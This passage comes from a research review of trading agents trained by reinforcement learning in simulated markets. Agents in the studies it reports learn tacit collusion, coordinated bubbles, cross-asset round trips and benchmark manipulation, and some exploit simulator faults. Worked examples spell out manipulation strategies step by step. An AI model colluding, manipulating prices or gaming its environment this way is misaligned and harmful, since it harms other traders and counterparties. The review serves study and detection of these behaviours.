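They attribute this to a bias in learning. Suppose a cautious order earns 60 on average and an aggressive one 62. The learning rate is fixed at 0.01, so each estimate mostly reflects the last few hundred results. If bad luck lowers the estimate for the aggressive order to 58, the learner switches to the cautious order and has little chance to correct the mistake once exploration has faded. If good luck raises the estimate to 66, the error corrects itself because the learner keeps using the aggressive order and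 the estimate drifts back to 62. Noise changes the profit on large orders most, so the learners tend to give those up, and both earn more when both make this mistake.

The learning rate has the effect this explanation predicts. In the noisy market, the index was 0.8–0.9 at the highest rate and 0.1–0.2 at the lowest. The discount factor hardly mattered, which also fits the explanation, because no speculator is avoiding a future punishment.

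Goldstein (2026) labels the price-trigger route "artificial intelligence" and the biased route "artificial stupidity". Dou and colleagues call both collusion because they define it by its outcome: profits are above the competitive level, and a speculator could gain by deviating at the other's expense. In the noisy market, a speculator with a better learning algorithm can take some of the other's profits. When both speculators used the highest learning rate, each had an index of about 0.8. When one used the lowest rate instead, its index was 1.2 and the other's was 0.1. When both used the lowest rate, each had an index of about 0.2. Each speculator therefore has a reason to improve its algorithm by lowering its learning rate, even though both lose if both do.

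Dou and colleagues reply that speculators who also learn which learning rate to use can settle on high rates together. This result makes the bias harder to dismiss as a beginner's error, but it assumes that no outsider enters with a better algorithm.

### Who pays, and what happens to prices

| $\xi$ | Standard deviation of noise orders | Profit of each speculator | Profit of information-insensitive investors | Profit of noise traders |
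|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 500 | 100 | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 500 | 250 | 54.5 | 16 | −125 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.54 | −0.28 (implied by the other figures) | −0.8 |

The price formula gives a simpler explanation for the shift in losses towards noise traders than Dou and colleagues do, who read it as a sign that the speculators profit from different victims under the two mechanisms. A noise trader's order moves the price against itself, which costs the trader $\sigma_u^2/\xi$ on average, where $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of noise orders. This gives 20, 125 and 0.8 for the last three rows, which exactly match the reported losses. The noise traders would lose the same amounts if the speculators competed, or if there were no speculators.

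The setting with $\xi = 5$ is meant to represent a market with few information-insensitive investors, where the market maker infers the value from the orders, but the inference still has a weight of only 0.4%. Dividing $\xi$ by 100 mainly makes the same noise 100 times larger relative to the speculators' orders, so this experiment is closer to another test of noise than to a test of how prices reveal information.

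Dou and colleagues plot market quality without listing values, but their formulas allow an estimate for the low-noise market. An index of 0.75 means the speculators trade about 12.5% less than they would under competition. Price informativeness, which the paper defines as the variance of speculators' orders divided by the variance of noise orders, is about 23% below the competitive level. If the asset is worth 2, the price is about 1.58 instead of 1.67, which makes the pricing error 25% larger.

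Liquidity, measured as the inverse of the share of an extra noise order that ends up with the market maker, falls by about 30%. But that share is less than a millionth in either case, and the price impact of an order stays at 0.002 per unit, so a customer would not notice the difference.

The price in the simulation becomes less informative because the speculators hold back purchases and sales that would have made it more accurate. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online magazine, attributes this loss to market manipulation, but that term doesn't fit, because the speculators don't push the price in either direction or send a false signal.

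### Planning a bubble together

Speculators cannot inflate a price and sell later when every asset expires after one period. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market where they can. The market adds positive-feedback investors, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means. Mizuta also found a way to exploit trend followers through a search, but with a single manipulator.

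An invented example shows how two speculators could profit. An asset is worth 10 dollars, and its price rises one cent for every 1,000 shares of net purchases. All trades in a step take place at the midpoint between the step's starting and ending prices. Feedback investors buy 250 shares for each cent the price rose in the previous step, or sell 250 for each cent it fell.

1. Each speculator buys 4,000 shares. The price rises from 10.00 to 10.08, and they pay 10.04 on average.
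2. The feedback investors buy 2,000 shares, and the price reaches 10.10.
3. The feedback investors buy another 500 shares while the speculators sell all 8,000 of theirs. The price falls to 10.025, and the speculators receive 10.0625 on average.

Each speculator makes 90 dollars. A speculator acting alone with the same 4,000 shares would make 45 dollars, and without the feedback investors the profit would be zero.

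A program that considered only its immediate reward would never start the sequence, because the first purchase costs four cents a share more than the asset is worth. Ordinary Q-learning could find the sequence only by trying it, and here both learners must try matching sequences at the same time. A planning program predicts how its purchase will change the later price and other traders' orders, so it can evaluate the sequence before trying it. Dou trains speculators with explicit planning modules of this kind, which Goldstein also calls "coupled Q-learning".

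Planning does not make the partners trustworthy, however. The table shows a speculator's profit in dollars once both have bought.

| Own choice | Other sells in step 3 | Other sells in step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sell in step 3 | 90 | −10 |
| Sell in step 2 | 120 | 40 |

Each speculator does better by selling early, whatever the other does. Dou calls this time inconsistency, because a plan that suited both at the start stops being in their interest once the bubble is large. Punishment is also weak, because if one speculator breaks the plan early, no large bubble forms for the other to burst. Dou reports that the trained speculators overcome both problems without communicating, by using "compounded price-trigger rules".

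The speculators' profit depends on the arbitrageurs' limits. If the arbitrageurs could sell 2,000 shares in step 2, they would absorb everything the feedback investors bought. The price would stay at 10.08, and the speculators would sell at an average of 10.04, exactly what they paid. If the arbitrageurs could sell only 1,000 shares, each speculator would still make 45 dollars.

In Dou's simulations, the speculators converge on creating and exploiting bubbles when feedback trading is strong. Some are negative bubbles, in which the speculators push the price below the asset's value and then buy back. Goldstein reports higher volatility, and crash-like reversals when the speculators unwind their positions together.

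Strong feedback could produce this behaviour even without collusion. If the feedback investors in the example bought 500 shares for each cent the price rose, instead of 250, a speculator whose partner waits would make 200 dollars by waiting too and only 160 by selling early. Neither speculator would then gain by selling early while the other waits, so waiting would need no enforcement. They would still be manipulating the price, since they profit from purchases they provoke.

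A researcher could distinguish these cases by forcing one trained speculator to sell early and checking whether it gains and whether the other retaliates in later rounds. Training one speculator alone would show how much of the bubble requires a partner. Removing the planning module without changing the market would show whether planning is necessary or only helps the speculators discover the strategy faster.

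### Two traders who must both buy

Large orders create a similar conflict even when no trader has private information. Suppose two traders must each buy 1,000 shares over two steps. The price rises one cent for every 1,000 shares bought, and both traders pay the price at the end of the step in which they buy.

| First-step purchases | Average cost above the starting price, in cents a share |
|---|---|
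| 500 each | 1.50 each |
| 750 and 500 | 1.44 and 1.63 |
| 667 each | 1.56 each |

The pair pays least when both traders split their orders evenly over time. But each trader can save by buying earlier, at the other's expense. In the Nash equilibrium, both buy two thirds in the first step and pay more than if they had both split their orders evenly.

Colluding traders would therefore be patient in this game, but patience is weak evidence of collusion. A trader alone in the market would also split its order evenly, so a learner that ignores its rival ends up with the same schedule as one that cooperates. Only a test of how each trader responds to the other's early purchases can distinguish cooperation from ignoring the rival.

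### ABIDES-MARL: learning on all sides of the market

*ABIDES-MARL* (Cheridito, Dupret and Wu, 2025) extends ABIDES so that a trader with a large order can learn alongside an informed trader and several market makers. The main technical problem was that if several learners each paused the simulation, as the single learner in ABIDES-Gym does, one might see the effect of another's order before choosing its own. In the new version, only one agent can pause the market, and it collects every learner's observations before letting any of them act. This matters for research on collusion because a leak of this kind could look like coordination.

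In the experiments, the traders submit their orders together, and then 2 or 20 market makers see the total and quote prices. Each episode has 20 rounds. The asset is worth about 10 dollars, and the buyer must acquire 1,000 shares. Each agent trains independently for 1,000 episodes with proximal policy optimisation, a method that adjusts a neural network in small steps.

Cheridito and colleagues first left out the large buyer and tested whether prices move towards the value that only the informed trader knows. Prices did so when the agents could use only simple linear rules. The pricing error halved in about two to four rounds with 20 market makers, and in about 0.5 to 1.5 rounds with two. When the agents could choose any order or quote, the error barely shrank with 20 market makers, and prices often reached a limit of the permitted range, 50% to 150% of the asset's value. With two market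 makers and the same freedom, errors hardly persisted from one round to the next.

According to Cheridito and colleagues, the price ran to the edge of the allowed range because agents exploited predictable behaviour and the price limits. An informed trader that pushes the price down to buy cheaply would be manipulating it. But a hard price limit is also a likely simulator fault, and the price path alone is not enough to tell whether the runs came from manipulation or from that fault.

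The buyer's results test whether joint training reached a Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium, retraining the buyer while the other agents' policies stay fixed should not lower its cost. The table shows the average price the buyer paid relative to the opening price, which was either 30% below or 30% above the asset's value. The market had 20 market makers, and the buyer had no aversion to unfinished orders.

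| Other agents' rules | Quotes visible | Opening price | Trained jointly | Retrained against fixed agents | Equal purchases each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | Below value | Bought nothing | +60% | +63% |
| Linear | No | Above value | Bought nothing | −1% | −7% |
| Linear | Yes | Below value | +101% | +80% | +74% |
| Linear | Yes | Above value | +15% | +11% | +8% |
| Flexible | No | Below value | −24% | −25% | −18% |
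| Flexible | No | Above value | −15% | −15% | −14% |
| Flexible | Yes | Below value | −28% | −29% | −28% |
| Flexible | Yes | Above value | −35% | −60% | −39% |

Retraining saved a quarter of the opening price in the last row. In both linear cases with visible quotes, buying the same amount every round beat the jointly trained policy. The learners had therefore clearly not reached a Nash equilibrium, and Cheridito and colleagues do not claim they had. They conclude that the other agents learned to exploit the buyer. In the two cases where the buyer bought nothing, failed training is a more likely explanation, because the penalty for 1,000 missing shares, as printed, is 10 million dollars, while the shares would have cost about 10,000 dollars.

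The market makers' reward is also a problem, because a market maker gains by quoting a worse price than its rival. Each receives its share of the order multiplied by the difference between its own quote and the average price. Suppose buyers want 100 shares, the previous price was 10.00 and two market makers both quote 10.10. Neither earns anything. If one raises its quote to 10.20, it gets a third of the order under the allocation rule and the average price becomes 10.133. It then earns 2.22 dollars, while the other loses 2.22.

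These rewards always sum to zero and do not depend on the asset's value. The market makers cannot raise their joint profit, so the experiment cannot detect collusion among them. When Cheridito and colleagues removed the informed trader, market makers quickly raised their quotes against the large buyer. They attribute this to missing information and suggest that the market makers anticipated a forced purchase. But the reward may explain the result, because it encourages higher quotes whenever buyers outnumber sellers.

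### What an order book would change

Neither Dou and colleagues' market for short-lived assets nor the experiments in ABIDES-MARL has a working queue of orders. ABIDES-MARL calls its list of quotes an order book, but the list ignores time priority, and all trades in a round take place at one average price. The underlying platform can match individual orders, so researchers could repeat the experiments with a real order book.

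In Dou and colleagues' model, speculators can infer a partner's aggression only from one price per period. In an order book, they would also see the size and timing of trades, which might let price-trigger strategies survive more noise. But a speculator could also trade more without revealing it immediately, by posting limit orders and waiting for others to trade against them.

Coordinated selling would probably become harder. In the order book from the first section, buyers wanted 300 shares at 10.00 and 500 at 9.99. If two speculators each have 300 shares to sell, the one who arrives first gets 10.00 and the other gets 9.99. In a larger bubble with few bids below the best one, the advantage of selling first could be much greater, which would make it more tempting to abandon the plan early.

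In an order book, speculators could also support a bubble with bids they plan to cancel, if some traders react to the queued orders. A simulation that includes such traders should therefore record profit from real purchases separately from profit from cancelled orders.

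## Linking assets, benchmarks and derivatives

In most of the markets described so far, a trader who pushed up a price could profit only by selling the same asset at the higher price. When the asset is linked to a second market, the trader can also profit there. In the first section, for example, the profit from a contract on the midprice more than covered the loss on a round trip in the shares.

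Two kinds of link matter here. Trading one asset can move the price of another, and a contract's payoff can depend on a price that the trader can move.

### When trading one asset moves another

Cross-impact is the effect of trading one asset on the price of another. With two assets and permanent impact proportional to volume, a matrix describes all the effects at once:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta p_1\\ \Delta p_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}Q_{11}&Q_{12}\\ Q_{21}&Q_{22}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}v_1\\ v_2\end{pmatrix}$$

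Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the numbers of shares of assets 1 and 2 that the trader buys. $Q_{11}$ and $Q_{22}$ measure how buying each asset changes its own price. $Q_{12}$ is the change in asset 1's price per share of asset 2 bought, and $Q_{21}$ is the change in asset 2's price per share of asset 1 bought. Lillo notes that anyone selling a whole portfolio has to allow for these effects, because they can make the sale more expensive.

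Michael Schneider and Fabrizio Lillo's *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* describes two sources of cross-impact. Investors often trade several assets at once, so purchases of one coincide with purchases of another. Market makers and arbitrageurs also revise their prices for one asset when a related asset moves. Only the second source helps a manipulator who trades alone.

To separate a trade's own effect from that of nearby trades, Schneider and Lillo studied Italian government bonds and kept only trades with no other trade in any bond from three seconds before to two seconds after. The estimated effect of trades on the same bond's price fell by a factor of about two, while cross-impact, the effect on other bonds' prices, fell by a factor of five to ten. A simulator that uses the unfiltered estimates may therefore greatly overstate how far a single trader can move the price of a second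 asset. The filtered estimates could understate it, since they also leave out trades that the first trade provoked.

### Four trades that earn 100 dollars

Suppose two assets both start at 10.00 dollars. Buying a share of either asset raises that asset's price by 0.0003 dollars. Buying a share of asset 2 also raises the price of asset 1 by 0.0002 dollars, but buying a share of asset 1 raises the price of asset 2 by only 0.0001 dollars. As in the single-asset examples, each trade executes halfway between the asset's price before and after the trade. The trader makes four trades of 1,000 shares each.

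| Trade | Execution price | Cash | Price of asset 1 afterwards | Price of asset 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy asset 1 | 10.15 | −10,150 | 10.30 | 10.10 |
| Buy asset 2 | 10.25 | −10,250 | 10.50 | 10.40 |
| Sell asset 1 | 10.35 | +10,350 | 10.20 | 10.30 |
| Sell asset 2 | 10.15 | +10,150 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The trader earns 200 dollars on asset 1, because buying asset 2 raised its price before the sale. It loses 100 dollars on asset 2, because it bought that asset after raising its price and sold it after lowering it again. The total is 100 dollars, or in general

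$$(Q_{12}-Q_{21})\,x_1x_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the quantities. Each asset's effect on its own price cancels out. Both prices end where they began, so in this model the trader can repeat the cycle forever. Someone who looked only at asset 2 would see a trader losing money.

The order of the trades matters, because buying asset 2 before asset 1, and selling them in that same order, would lose 100 dollars. On a plot of one holding against the other, the four trades trace a square, and the profit is the area inside it multiplied by the difference between the two cross-impacts. The same rule gives the profit of any round trip in this model. In Schneider and Lillo's own example, the trader buys asset 1 while selling asset 2, then buys back asset 2, then sells asset 1. This traces a triangle, so with 1,000 shares of each asset the trader would earn 50 dollars.

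A half-spread of 2.5 cents on each of the 4,000 shares traded costs 100 dollars and removes the profit from the four trades. Larger trades can still be profitable, because the gain grows with the product of the quantities, while the spread cost grows only with their sum. With 2,000 shares of each asset, the gain is 400 dollars and the spread costs 200. In a real order book, orders of that size would also use up the shares at the best prices, an effect the linear formula leaves out.

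### What rules out a profitable round trip

Schneider and Lillo extend the single-asset results on dynamic arbitrage to impact that fades. A function called the decay kernel gives the share of a trade's impact that remains after a certain time. They assume that it is bounded, never increases and is continuous at the moment of the trade, which covers both permanent impact and impact that fades exponentially. Under these assumptions, they prove that the absence of dynamic arbitrage requires three things of cross-impact:

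- A sale has to move the other price as far down as a purchase of the same size moves it up.
- Cross-impact has to be proportional to the trading speed.
- The immediate effect of asset 1 on asset 2 has to equal the effect of asset 2 on asset 1.

If all impacts fade in the same way, symmetric cross-impact must also not exceed $\sqrt{Q_{11}Q_{22}}$. For example, say each asset has an own-impact of 0.0003, but the cross-impact is 0.0004 in both directions. A trader buys 1,000 shares of asset 1 and sells 1,000 of asset 2 at the same time. Asset 1 falls by 10 cents because the sale of asset 2 lowers its price more than the purchase raises it, and asset 2 rises by 10 cents for the opposite reason. On average, the trader buys at 9.95 and sells at 10.05. If it waits until the impact has faded and then reverses both trades, it gets the same buying and selling prices again, for a total profit of 200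 dollars.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Even linear and symmetric cross-impact allows a profitable round trip if it fades much faster than each asset's impact on itself. Schneider and Lillo cite a result by Alfonsi, Klöck and Schied for exponential decay. If both assets' own impacts fade at the same rate and cross-impact is half as strong as own impact, manipulation is impossible as long as cross-impact fades at least as fast as own impact and no more than twice as fast.

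### How large the asymmetry is in real data

Schneider and Lillo tested whether cross-impact was symmetric among 33 Italian government bonds over 194 trading days in 2014 and 2015. They expected unusually strong cross-impact because bonds from the same government are close substitutes, but it was only about a tenth of the impact of a bond's trades on its own price. At the 5% significance level, their tests rejected symmetry for 11–16% of the 528 pairs, depending on the method, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

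They then estimated what the three-phase strategy would earn in the six pairs with the most consistent asymmetry. The gain would cover about 0.01% of the spread costs if the trader completed the strategy within three market trades, and 0.5% if it lasted for 100 trades. The four-trade example, in which the gain equals the spread cost, is therefore at least 200 times more favourable to the manipulator than their estimates for these bonds.

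The spread may give less protection against a learner than this suggests. A trader who posts limit orders earns half the spread when those orders are filled, and some theorists ignore the spread because a skilled strategy mixes limit and market orders. But the four trades have to happen in the right sequence, which a trader cannot control if it waits for others to accept its prices.

A simulator can easily contain an asymmetry that the real market doesn't have. Estimates of $Q_{12}$ and $Q_{21}$ from limited data will differ by chance, and if a researcher puts both into a price formula without a spread, a learner can trade around the loop indefinitely. The researcher can remove this fault by replacing the two estimates with their average. The bond data also showed concave impact, which the theory rules out. Schneider and Lillo caution that traders adjust their orders to the volume on offer,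 so the measured curve need not be the one a manipulator would face.

### Several traders and several assets

Symmetric cross-impact can still produce strange trading when several traders interact. Cordoni and Lillo (2021), in *Instabilities in Multi-Asset and Multi-Agent Market Impact Games*, study traders who must each complete given orders in several assets at the lowest cost. Every trade moves prices through a symmetric matrix $Q$, and this impact fades over time. Each trade also costs the trader $\theta$ times the square of its size, which can represent a fee or the cost of immediate execution. The traders do not learn, and Cordoni and Lillo calculate the Nash equilibrium directly.

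In one example, a seller has to sell one unit of asset 1, and an arbitrageur has no order to complete but can trade for profit. Both can also trade asset 2, although neither needs to hold it. The table gives expected costs, and a negative cost is a profit.

| | Arbitrageur trades asset 1 only | Arbitrageur trades both assets |
|---|---|---|
| Seller trades asset 1 only | Seller 0.4882, arbitrageur −0.0370 | Seller 0.4935, arbitrageur −0.0412 |
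| Seller trades both assets | Seller 0.4836, arbitrageur −0.0334 | Seller 0.4885, arbitrageur −0.0377 |

The seller and the arbitrageur each do better by trading both assets, whatever the other does. The seller saves about 1% and the arbitrageur earns 11–13% more. A learner with an order in one asset may therefore start trading a related one to protect itself from an arbitrageur, so trading the second asset is poor evidence of manipulation on its own.

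The arbitrageur's profit also depends on who else is in the market. It earns 0.0996 when the other traders are two identical sellers, but it doesn't trade when they are a seller and a buyer of the same size. Cordoni and Lillo prove that it doesn't trade whenever the other traders' orders add up to zero in every asset. A learner of this type could therefore have no profitable strategy to learn in a simulation whose background orders always balance.

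When $\theta$ is too low, the equilibrium becomes unstable, meaning that traders switch between buying and selling from one moment to the next and the price swings with them. Specialists call this "transaction-triggered price manipulation", but the name is misleading here because a trader with an order to complete both buys and sells to lower its cost, and no round trip needs to be profitable by itself.

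For two traders who care only about expected cost, Cordoni and Lillo prove that the market is unstable whenever $\theta$ is below

$$\theta^* = \frac{G(0)\,\lambda_{\max}}{4}$$

where $G(0)$ is the strength of impact at the moment of the trade and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $Q$. The eigenvalue measures the impact of the portfolio that moves prices most. If every asset has an own impact of 1 and every pair a cross-impact of $q$, that portfolio contains equal amounts of all $M$ assets. Buying one unit of each moves every price by $1+q(M-1)$, which is also the eigenvalue.

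For $J$ traders, they conjecture that the threshold is $J-1$ times as high, and their numerical results differ from this by about 0.1% on average. The table shows the thresholds for $q=0.5$ and $G(0)=1$, of which only the one in the first row has been proved.

| | 1 asset | 2 assets | 11 assets | 101 assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 traders | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 12.75 |
| 3 traders | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 25.5 |
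| 11 traders | 2.5 | 3.75 | 15 | 127.5 |

The table holds the impact of each trade constant, so it does not show that larger real markets are less stable. If cross-impact shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of assets, as one theoretical model predicts, the eigenvalue stays bounded. For it to stay bounded as the number of traders $J$ grows, each trader's impact would have to shrink at least as fast as $1/J$. Theory often gives $1/\sqrt J$, which is too slow, and Cordoni and Lillo regard the evidence from real markets as ambiguous.

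In a simulation, however, the researcher sets the price impact. Adding learners or assets to a price formula without rescaling it may create the instability, and learners close to equilibrium would then rapidly alternate between buying and selling. That behaviour would look like manipulation or failed training, though it need not be either.

The threshold also depends on what the traders hold. With 2,000 assets and $q=0.2$, it is about 100. It drops to 0.2 if one trader's purchases and sales add up to zero across all assets and the other is an arbitrageur, because then neither trades the equally weighted portfolio. This protection is weaker when cross-impact is stronger within industries than between them. In a simulation with ten industries and the same two types of trader, trading still oscillated in every asset.

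### A contract that settles on a price

A benchmark is a published reference price or rate. In *Robust Benchmark Design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2014) point out that the data behind a benchmark come from the reports or transactions of people whose profits may depend on it. They mention the scandals over LIBOR, a former reference rate for loans between banks, and over foreign exchange benchmarks.

Such a contract is an extreme case of asymmetric cross-impact. Buying the shares raises the payment on the contract, but buying the contract need not move the share price. In the four-trade example, the contract takes the place of asset 1, and $Q_{21}$ is zero.

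Suppose a trader already holds a contract that pays the benchmark price of $N$ shares. It buys $y$ shares while the exchange records the price, and each share raises the benchmark by $q$ dollars. Buying the shares and selling them again later costs $cy^2$ dollars. The trader's profit from the manipulation is

$$Nqy-cy^2$$

which is highest at $y=Nq/2c$, where it equals $N^2q^2/4c$. The table uses $q=0.0001$ and $c=0.0002$.

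| Shares in the contract | Best purchase | Rise in the benchmark | Gain on the contract | Loss on the shares | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,500 | $0.25 | $2,500 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | $0.50 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Doubling the contract size doubles the price distortion and quadruples the profit. Without a fixed cost or a spread, even a small contract makes a small manipulation profitable. A spread makes manipulation unprofitable for contracts below a certain size.

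The size of the contract matters in practice. Zhang (2019) observes that the volume of contracts that settle on a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trades used to calculate it. A trader can therefore hold an exposure many times larger than the purchases needed to move the benchmark. Contracts that settle on benchmarks exist for oil, gas, gold, cattle, stocks, interest rates and currencies.

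Some benchmarks, such as the S&P 500 share index, combine several prices. This may make them harder to manipulate, since the trader has to move many assets, but cross-impact weakens that protection because buying one asset can also raise the prices of others. In the four-trade example, buying 1,000 shares of asset 1 raises its price by 30 cents and the price of asset 2 by 10 cents, so an index that averages the two rises by 20 cents. Without cross-impact, it would rise by 15 cents.

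### Training an agent that holds the contract

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a market whose transactions determine a benchmark. One trader, the manipulator, has holdings outside the market, and their value depends on the benchmark. The many background traders have no such holdings and follow zero-intelligence strategies. The manipulator uses either a zero-intelligence strategy or one learned through deep reinforcement learning.

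The manipulator earned less from its trades in the market but gained significantly more through the benchmark. The traders' combined surplus from the market fell, but their total surplus, including the manipulator's gain from the benchmark, rose.

Whether manipulation appears to create value, as in that last result, depends on whom one counts. In an invented example, manipulation costs the manipulator 30 dollars and the background traders 20 dollars in the market, but earns the manipulator 200 dollars on its contract. The people trading in this market gain 150 dollars in total, but whoever holds the other side of the contract loses 200 dollars, so society as a whole loses 50 dollars. Shearer and Rauterberg conclude that, under natural assumptions, the manipulation harms both the market and third parties who hold the opposite side of the benchmark.

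The manipulator in this experiment needs only a price that moves when it trades and a contract whose payoff depends on that price. Unlike a spoofer, it doesn't have to mislead other traders. Wang and Wellman's spoofer had no effect on markets that contained only zero-intelligence traders, who ignore the order queues. A market that is safe from spoofing can therefore still be open to benchmark manipulation.

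The result is less informative about learning, because *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019), an earlier version of the study, found the same pattern of gains and losses with only zero-intelligence strategies. The harm comes from the contract, and a simple scripted strategy is enough to cause it. Learning could increase the harm if the trained agent found a way to move the benchmark that was cheaper or harder to detect.

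Researchers can check whether a trained agent responds to the contract by changing the contract's size and retraining the agent. An agent with no contract should stop pushing the price. One with the opposite exposure should push it down, and in the simple model above, one with twice the exposure should trade twice as much. If the agent buys heavily in all these cases, something other than the benchmark explains its trades.

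### When an honest trader produces the same pattern

Trading near the time a benchmark is set is common and often legitimate. The consultancy Cornerstone Research notes in *A Contextual Approach to Benchmark Manipulation Claims* that hedging, index rebalancing and the duty to get clients a good price often produce the same trading patterns as manipulation.

A dealer may promise to sell a client 10,000 shares at the benchmark price. The safest time for the dealer to buy those shares is while the exchange is setting the benchmark, because the average cost will then be close to the price the client pays. These purchases push the benchmark up, and the dealer gains if it ends above that average cost. A manipulator with a contract on 10,000 shares also buys in that period and gains from a higher benchmark, so the manipulator's trades and exposure have the same direction as the dealer's.

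A simulation can distinguish buying shares to deliver them from buying shares to move a benchmark more easily than a court can. The researcher retrains the agent in a market where the benchmark comes from a paired run without the agent's trades, so the agent can no longer influence the payment. A dealer who has to deliver shares would still buy about 10,000 of them, while an agent that traded only to move the benchmark would have no reason to buy any. If a dealer does both, the change in the size and timing of the purchases shows how much of the trading depended on moving the benchmark.

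In July 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued an interim order against the trading firm Jane Street. SEBI alleged that on certain days the firm bought bank shares and futures in the morning, which supported the Bank Nifty share index, while it built up much larger positions in index options that would gain if the index fell. The firm then allegedly sold the shares and futures later in the day, accepting losses on the shares to earn more on the options.

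Jane Street denied manipulation and described its trading as index arbitrage, which is trading on price differences between an index's derivatives and the shares in the index. It took the case to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal in September 2025. The interim order contains allegations, not final findings, and the case is not evidence about what learning programs do. The case is relevant because the alleged profit was in a different market from the alleged distortion, so a simulation would need both markets to reproduce the alleged scheme.

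### Who creates the link in a simulated market

Very few simulations allow learners to trade linked assets. None of the order-book experiments described so far trains several learners to trade several linked assets on an exchange that matches individual orders. Shearer and Rauterberg connect one market to an outside holding, which is simpler than adding a second market where the agent can also trade. Some artificial markets have several assets but no learners. *Scalable Agent-Based Modeling for Complex Financial Market Simulations* (2023) cites one with zero-intelligence traders.

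The designer of such a market must decide which traders transmit price changes from one asset to the other, and this choice largely determines whether manipulation is profitable. Suppose two assets should have the same price, and each share traded moves the price of asset 1 by $0.0003 and that of asset 2, which is less liquid, by $0.0006. For each cent of difference between the two prices, an arbitrageur buys 10 shares of the cheaper asset and sells 10 of the more expensive one.

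If the learner buys 1,000 shares of asset 1, the gap is 30 cents, so the arbitrageur buys 300 shares of asset 2 and raises its price by 18 cents. If the learner instead buys 1,000 shares of asset 2, the gap is 60 cents, so the arbitrageur buys 600 shares of asset 1 and also raises its price by 18 cents. Counting only this first response, cross-impact is 0.00018 dollars a share in both directions. Because of this symmetry, the four-trade loop earns nothing, even though a trade in asset 2 moves its own price twice as much as an equal trade in asset 1.

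A follower could replace the arbitrageur, watching asset 1 but trading only asset 2. It would buy 10 shares for each cent that asset 1 rises and sell 10 for each cent that it falls. Each share of asset 1 bought would still raise the price of asset 2 by 0.00018 dollars, but buying asset 2 would no longer affect the price of asset 1. A learner who bought 1,000 shares of asset 2, then 1,000 of asset 1, and then sold asset 2 before asset 1 would now earn 180 dollars before the spread. Like the imbalance traders in Byrd's market, the follower applies a fixed rule that the learner can trigger at will.

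The learners' rewards affect what a study finds as much as the background traders do. In the four-trade example, the trades in asset 2 lost 100 dollars. If a researcher assigns a separate learner to each asset and rewards each for its own profit, the learner that trades asset 2 has no reason to take part, and the study will probably find no manipulation. A single learner that trades both assets, or two that share their profit, could discover the manipulation. Similarly, if a trading firm uses a separate program for each market, rewarding the programs for the firm's total profit gives them a reason to accept losses in one market for gains in another.

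Exploration is also harder with two assets. Suppose a learner chooses at random among five actions, which are buying or selling a fixed quantity of either asset and waiting. Of the 625 possible sequences of four actions, four complete the loop in the profitable direction, because the learner can start at any of the loop's four steps, and another four complete it in the losing direction. The learner would complete the profitable loop about once in 156 attempts. If it could also choose among ten order sizes, it would have 41 actions, and matching sizes would become much rarer. Before interpreting a failure to manipulate, a researcher should run the loop as a fixed script to confirm that it earns money, and then check how often the learner tried it during training.

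## Checking whether a result comes from the market or from the simulator

A learner that makes money in a simulated market may have misled other traders, honestly predicted what they would do, or exploited a mistake in the simulated exchange. Five checks help to tell these apart. The first two, testing the learner's conduct and looking for simulator faults, require only the trained policy and the existing simulator. The third, varying the set-up, requires new training. The fourth, testing the simulator's realism, requires real market data. The fifth is a statistical power calculation, which determines how many runs the other checks need.

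### Running the market with and without the suspect orders

A paired run repeats a simulated day with one change and the same random seed, the number from which the program generates its random events. To test for spoofing, a researcher can compare three versions. In the visible version, every trader sees the suspect orders. In the hidden version, the orders stay in the book and can trade, but other traders receive a copy of the book without them. In the third version, the researcher removes the orders.

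The table shows a learner's profit in dollars in an invented example. The learner owns 300 shares, posts a large bid, sells the shares and cancels the bid.

| Seed | Visible | Hidden | Removed | Visible minus hidden | Hidden minus removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 35 | 36 | 6 | −1 |
| 2 | −58 | −63 | −63 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 112 | 103 | 105 | 9 | −2 |
| 4 | −23 | −27 | −28 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 18 | 12 | 12.5 | 6 | −0.5 |

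The learner earns about 6 dollars from other traders' reactions to its bid. The mechanical effects of the bid, such as accidental fills or a queue that stops the price from falling, are too small to distinguish from zero. The learner would still make two thirds of its average profit if nobody saw the bid.

Pairing the runs makes such a small effect measurable. Profit ranges from −58 to 112 dollars across the seeds, so comparing four visible runs with four unrelated hidden runs would give a standard error of about 52 dollars. The two runs in a pair share the same random events, so most of the effect of those events cancels out when one profit is subtracted from the other, and the standard error is 1.1 dollars.

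The researcher should also record the midprice and the other traders' gains and losses. Suppose the midprice at the time of the sale was 2 cents higher in the visible runs than in the hidden runs, which on 300 shares accounts for the whole 6 dollars. Suppose also that the traders who read the book lost 18 dollars more in the visible runs, and that the other 12 dollars went to bystanders. These results would fit spoofing. If the price had not moved before the sale, or the readers had lost nothing extra, the profit would need another explanation.

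The timing of the learner's cancellations is more informative than their rate, because honest traders also cancel most of their orders. If a bid disappears just after each sale, in run after run, that is evidence that the two orders are linked.

Hiding a policy's orders from other agents changes how they act, which may in turn change the actions of a policy that reads the book. The hidden version is therefore worth running twice, once with the policy free to react and once with the exact actions it took in the visible run. Completed purchases need a different test because they use up shares, which can't be hidden. The researcher can instead give trend followers the prices from a paired run without the learner, so that they no longer react to its purchases.

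### Why the same seed is not enough

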